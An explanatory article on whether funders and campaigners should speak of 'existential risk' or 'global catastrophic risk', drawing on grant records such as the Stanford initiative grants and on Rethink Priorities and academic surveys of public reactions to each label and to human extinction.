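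The new structure has a fund named after each of the two old portfolios and a separate fund for AI. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a September 2026 call for people to found AI safety organisations, opens by saying that the world "is not ready for transformative AI" and uses neither of the older labels in its introduction.

Few funders now advertise either label. None of the eleven funders in the 2026 bulletin has "existential" or "catastrophic" in its name. Those words are more common in the names of the organisations that receive funding.

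### One Stanford project under both names

Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards teach a course at Stanford called "Preventing Human Extinction". They also led the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which organised research, fellowships and talks for students. Open Philanthropy paid for this work over several years, and its grant descriptions moved freely between the two labels:

| Grant | Amount | Purpose, in the funder's terms |
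|---|---|---|
| To Stanford University, December 2019 | $250,000 | Student education about global catastrophic risks |
| To the initiative, January 2021 | $1,500,000 | Student education about global catastrophic risks |
| For summer fellowships, March 2021 | $210,000 | Stipends, within work on global catastrophic risks |
| For the Stanford Existential Risks Conference | Up to $24,000 | Copies of Ord's *The Precipice* |
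| For summer fellowships, June 2022 | $400,000 | Mentors for students in existential risk reduction |
| To the initiative, general support | $630,000 | A community focused on global catastrophic risk reduction |

The grants total about $3 million. The largest appears in Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, a title that contains both labels. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks" but describes the field as existential risk reduction. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university groups.

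Open Philanthropy originally placed the March 2021 fellowship grant within work on global catastrophic risks. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry lists it under a third name, "Navigating Transformative AI", which was first used for the programme years after the students had finished their fellowships.

In his letter, Berger gives yet another account of how this work began. He wrote that in 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to what became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers that was then a side project of students connected with the Stanford initiative. The programme began with five fellows and now takes around 100 in each of several cohorts a year. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The year and amount of the grant match the first one in the table, which paid for teaching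 about global catastrophic risks in general. If they are the same grant, money for the broad subject ended up supporting work on one hazard, and the grant's original label had little to do with that.

Other donors could also support the Stanford initiative under either label. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* recommends it to entrepreneurs who want to give money away, describes "global catastrophic and existential risks" as a single issue, and cites Open Philanthropy's support. Similarly, Open Philanthropy gave $301,800 to the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory in 2024 through its programme for global catastrophic risks.

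These grants show that funders who use one label will support projects that use the other, but not whether either name put off potential donors.

### Whether the label drew the money

Open Philanthropy seems mostly to have changed its funding before it changed the names of its causes. AI rose from a tentative third place in 2014 to a major priority in 2016 under the same label. Technical AI safety grants tripled in 2025, after a call for proposals early in the year, but the AI programme did not change its name until October. The choice of name was also unlikely to sway Tuna and Moskovitz, since the staff who advised them spent months investigating hazards before recommending anything.

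Outside donors might be more sensitive to names. Their giving through Coefficient Giving more than doubled in 2025, but the organisation adopted its new name only in November. Longview kept its name that year, and the money it directed also more than doubled, to over $60 million. Both organisations were raising money while AI was advancing quickly and making some potential donors rich. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Wealth on that scale would increase donations to AI safety under almost any name.

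A label can still affect spending by defining a category. In its first survey of the field, Open Philanthropy asked whether a donor should work on particular hazards or on global catastrophic risks as a whole. In 2015, once its staff had a broad view of the hazards, they began looking for projects that would help with several at once, such as securing food supplies. A funder needs a name for the whole class of hazards before opening a budget for it, and the Stanford grants for general teaching came from such a budget.

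This is a better argument for having some common label than for preferring one of the two. The recruitment team did much the same work before and after it changed its name.

Researchers could use grant records to test whether the change of name in about 2023 altered anyone's judgement. Under both names, Open Philanthropy graded grants in this portfolio from tier 1, the best, to tier 5, the lowest it was willing to fund. If the new question about endangering billions mattered, refuges and similar projects should have received worse grades after the change, while work on survivable pandemics or nuclear war should have received better ones. Researchers would need the rejected applications as well as the successful ones, because a name might have its effect mainly by discouraging people from applying. They would also have to account for the arrival of much more capable AI chatbots at about the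 same time.

It is hard to tell whether the new name of Longview's fund attracted small donors. The obvious comparison is with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes similar grants and kept its name. If the new name helped, donations to Longview's fund should have grown faster after the change. But Giving What We Can stopped handling publicity for Longview's fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund has been reorganising, so a difference between them could have several causes.

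A fund could avoid these problems by running an experiment on its own mailing list. A randomly chosen half of the recipients would get an appeal to reduce "existential risk", and the rest would get the same appeal for the same projects, but with the term "global catastrophic risk" instead. Any difference in giving too large to be chance would be due to the label.

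## How the public responds to each label

The published evidence closest to that mailing-list experiment comes from surveys in which people rated how much they liked each name. "Longtermism" scored poorly and "global catastrophic risk reduction" scored well. There is less evidence on "existential risk", although the naming debate depends on it.

### The private tests of 2022

In a 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs surveys for effective altruist groups. He reported that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best among terms for describing risk when tested on educated members of the general public, and "a fair amount better" than "existential risk". He gave no scores, sample sizes or question wording.

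Outsiders have only MacAskill's summary of the tests. One reader looked for them on Rethink's website and could not find them. Rethink later mentioned them in *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, a proposal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. Rethink explained there that more than 80 per cent of its survey projects were private commissions, many of which it could not share.

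MacAskill concluded that "longtermism" and "existential risk" got similarly good reactions, but the three best-performing messages he quoted are weak support for this. None of them used the word "longtermism", and two were about risk. One warned of pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, and another warned that your children or grandchildren might well face such a threat. The third was about ensuring a good future for our children's grandchildren and mentioned no danger. One reader thought the risk messages had simply done better.

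### One description under two names

In 2024 Rethink Priorities ran and published three pilot studies. The second, with about 2,100 American adults, is the most useful for comparing the labels. Rethink randomly divided the sample into three groups. One group of 690 saw only the names of nine ideas, including "existential risk reduction", "global catastrophic risk reduction" and "longtermism". Another 696 people saw only descriptions, and 710 saw both. Everyone answered on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", and Rethink weighted the answers to match the adult population.

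Rethink gave both risk labels the same description, of a field that tries to reduce threats that "place civilization at risk", such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. Each person in the third group saw it under one of the two names, chosen at random, so any difference between the two ratings in that group must come from the names or from chance. No other pair of risk or future-related ideas in the study allows such a clean comparison. "Longtermism", for example, had its own description, so its low score could be due to the word or to the idea.

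Rethink charted the ratings but didn't state in its text how large the gap between the two labels was or whether it was statistically significant. It did report that "global catastrophic risk reduction", as a name alone, scored only just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving", two of the best-liked names. "Existential security" did relatively poorly and "longtermism" worse. Rethink's only comment on "existential risk reduction" was that people liked the name significantly more than "longtermism", so the gap between the two risk labels could be negligible or fairly large.

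The gap may shrink once people know what the names refer to. Most names shown alone scored well below their descriptions, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, and Rethink suggests that they did not know what the names meant. When people also saw a description, they became more positive about essentially everything except longtermism. If "existential" is at a disadvantage mostly because it is obscure, one sentence of explanation may remove much of that disadvantage.

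The study could not reliably have detected a small gap in the third group, because at most about 355 people saw the description under each name. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1.2 points, the study would have missed a true gap of a quarter of a point about one time in five, and smaller gaps more often. Rethink says its samples allowed it to confidently identify only relatively large differences.

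The shared description also suits "global catastrophic risk" better than "existential risk". It refers to threats that put civilisation at risk, which is close to what Bostrom and Ćirković meant by global catastrophic risks. It does not mention extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which people who prefer "existential risk" want that phrase to convey. The design isolates the effect of the words very well, but it doesn't test how people would react to existential risk if someone explained Bostrom's idea to them.

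### Broad labels and particular causes

Rethink's third pilot asked about 1,200 British adults to rate seven ideas, each with its name and description. Four of the averages are public:

| Idea | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

David Moss, who manages the survey team, would expect about 78 per cent of people to rate AI safety above longtermism, 61 per cent to rate it above effective giving, and only 51 per cent to rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction. AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction were thus practically tied for the lead, and pandemic preparedness was about as popular. When Rethink asked which topic people wanted to learn more about, global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind. Pandemic preparedness did poorly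 on this question, perhaps because people felt after Covid-19 that they knew enough about it.

These results support using "global catastrophic risk" instead of "longtermism" when talking to the public, but not instead of "existential risk", which the British study did not include. A prediction-market page, *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, lists all seven items, including effective altruism, pandemic preparedness and climate change action.

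The longtermism result has more than one possible explanation. The description of longtermism mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed familiar dangers. Moss thought people might dislike the abstraction or the distance in time, or might distrust anything ending in "ism".

The first pilot came closer to testing the word "extinction". About 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, and for each cause Rethink randomly showed them a moderate or a more controversial description. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". The controversial description of pandemics mentioned man-made diseases and the possible destruction of humanity.

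Controversial descriptions were generally less popular than moderate ones, and much less popular for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. For pandemics the two versions were about equally popular, so talk of humanity's destruction does not always put people off. Rethink suggested that Covid-19 may have made such language seem less alarmist. The mention of extinction was not the only difference between the AI descriptions, because only the moderate one included a promise of research and regulation. Rethink said it would need larger studies to find out whether the word "extinction" itself put people off.

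Before publishing, Rethink tested whether people could predict its findings. It opened six markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, and the favoured answer was right in only two. Bettors correctly expected Americans to prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", and "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security". They wrongly expected Britons to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, to prefer effective giving to both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and to be more curious about pandemic preparedness than about AI safety.

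Getting two out of six right is weak evidence that bettors are worse than chance, since someone tossing a coin would do that badly about a third of the time. But in three of their four mistakes, they overrated effective altruism's own brands compared with work on risks. People who argue about names without data may be making the same mistake.

### Whether people see extinction as a separate kind of disaster

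A person can like the phrase "existential risk reduction" without accepting the reason for the category, which is that extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people accept that reason, using a version of Parfit's comparison of peace and two nuclear wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first or the second step down was the greater loss. Choosing the second step meant judging extinction "uniquely bad".

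The researchers gave each participant one of five versions of the question. The first was the plain version. In the second, the victims were zebras. In the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The fifth described a utopia without war, crime or sadness, which survivors of the smaller catastrophe would also reach. The table shows the share of participants who judged extinction uniquely bad.

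| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause was existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The last column is based on only 71 people, recruited through effective altruist newsletters and groups. The American increase for sterility over the plain question could be due to chance, but the other increases among the public are too large for that.

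Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims, so the deaths of the last fifth of humanity seem to add comparatively little to the harm of losing the other four-fifths. When the victims are zebras or nobody dies, people give less weight to the immediate harm, and more of them treat the end of the species as the greater loss. Reminding people to consider the future has a similar effect.

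The researchers attribute the jump in the utopia version to how good the future would be, but a less obvious explanation is that they also told participants that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" after the smaller catastrophe. The plain question doesn't mention recovery, so a participant who feared, like Beckstead, that civilisation might never recover could reasonably answer that the first step was worse. The utopia version includes both premises of the case for focusing on extinction, that the future would be hugely valuable and that recovery is certain, and most people given both accept the conclusion. It also mentions that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may have persuaded a few more people.

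In *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), an article for the Future of Life Institute, the researchers warned that laypeople's views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable", because small changes in wording shifted them so much. The findings mean that the public already accepts the usual reason for worrying about global catastrophes, that many people would die, but the further reason for singling out existential catastrophes takes some explaining. Participants saw neither label, so the study doesn't show which one would lead more people to that further reason.

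Newer research confirms that most people think extinction would be bad. Schubert and colleagues had found that 78 per cent of Americans called it bad when the only alternative was "not bad". Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and between 66 and 70 per cent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample called it bad.

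In one of their American samples, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, people ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People readily endorse a worthy cause when nothing else is competing for the money, which is also a reason to be careful with Rethink's high ratings.

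Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction was. The median American answer was 5 per cent within a century, well above the 1 per cent that Nanda considered enough to justify working on AI. Yet the median American thought that the chance would have to be 30 per cent before extinction deserved top priority. The researchers tried to change people's minds in two experiments:

- In the first, some of the 1,000 participants began by saying how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This halved the median threshold they later gave for extinction, from 20 per cent to 9.5, but did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues.
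- In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by stakes. The training had no effect on priorities either, and it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5.

Coleman and colleagues' results should discourage campaigners who hope that "existential" will win people over by making the size of the stakes clear. "Global catastrophic risk" might do no better, but the researchers did not ask about disasters with survivors, and they list that comparison as future work.

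### Extinction as a message about AI

AI campaigners have tested messages about extinction against messages about other AI worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and don't see how extinction relates to their own lives.

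This is consistent with the high rating for AI safety in Rethink's British study, where the description mentioned only research and regulation. It doesn't help much in choosing between the two labels, because job losses and harm to children are not global catastrophic risks under most definitions, so a campaign that followed this advice would use neither label.

Few people used to name AI as a likely cause of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three likeliest causes of extinction by 2100 in their own words. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that about 7 per cent of the Americans and 11 per cent of the Dutch mentioned AI. A post on LessWrong, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, gives a higher figure from a survey of 300 Americans. The post describes the method as rough, notes that some participants contradicted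 themselves, and expresses doubt that the 24 per cent means much by itself, but confidence that awareness is rising. Answers from 2022 or even 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to either label now.

### From liking to giving

None of these surveys measured donations, and someone who rates "global catastrophic risk reduction" six out of seven may never give it any money. Rethink also had each respondent rate several ideas in a row. Moss pointed out that this encourages people to compare the ideas, whereas someone who picks up a leaflet normally sees only one name. He wanted later studies to show each person one realistic advertisement and record whether they asked to join a mailing list.

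Public ratings are also a poor guide to what the field's few large donors will do. They matter more for recruitment, small donors and politicians who have to defend a programme to voters. Even there, averages can mislead. Among effective altruists, "existential risk" might attract fewer people but more of those who go on to make it their career, and a seven-point survey of the general population would not identify them.

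Donors on Manifund paid for some of Rethink's pilots, and Open Philanthropy, which had a stake in the results, then recommended a grant of $88,240 through its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme. Open Philanthropy had already renamed its portfolio by then, so the pilots can't have prompted the change, though they could be used to justify it. Rethink published its question wording and told readers not to change their views too much on the basis of pilots. The private commissions are a bigger worry, because if clients keep most tests to themselves, outsiders can't know whether the published results are typical.

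Rethink has since tested effective altruism's own slogans. In *Framing EA*, Moss (2025) found in two experiments that taglines containing "doing good better" got less support than others, while changing the noun that described the movement made little difference. Some wording changes matter much more than others, and people are bad at guessing which. The team next planned to compare AI framings with general effective altruist ones, which would not add to the 2024 pilot's findings on the two risk labels.

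The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a plan to ask the public about both human extinction and catastrophes that might lead to it. The researchers plan to ask which policies people support and how much effort they think society should put into these dangers rather than basic needs.
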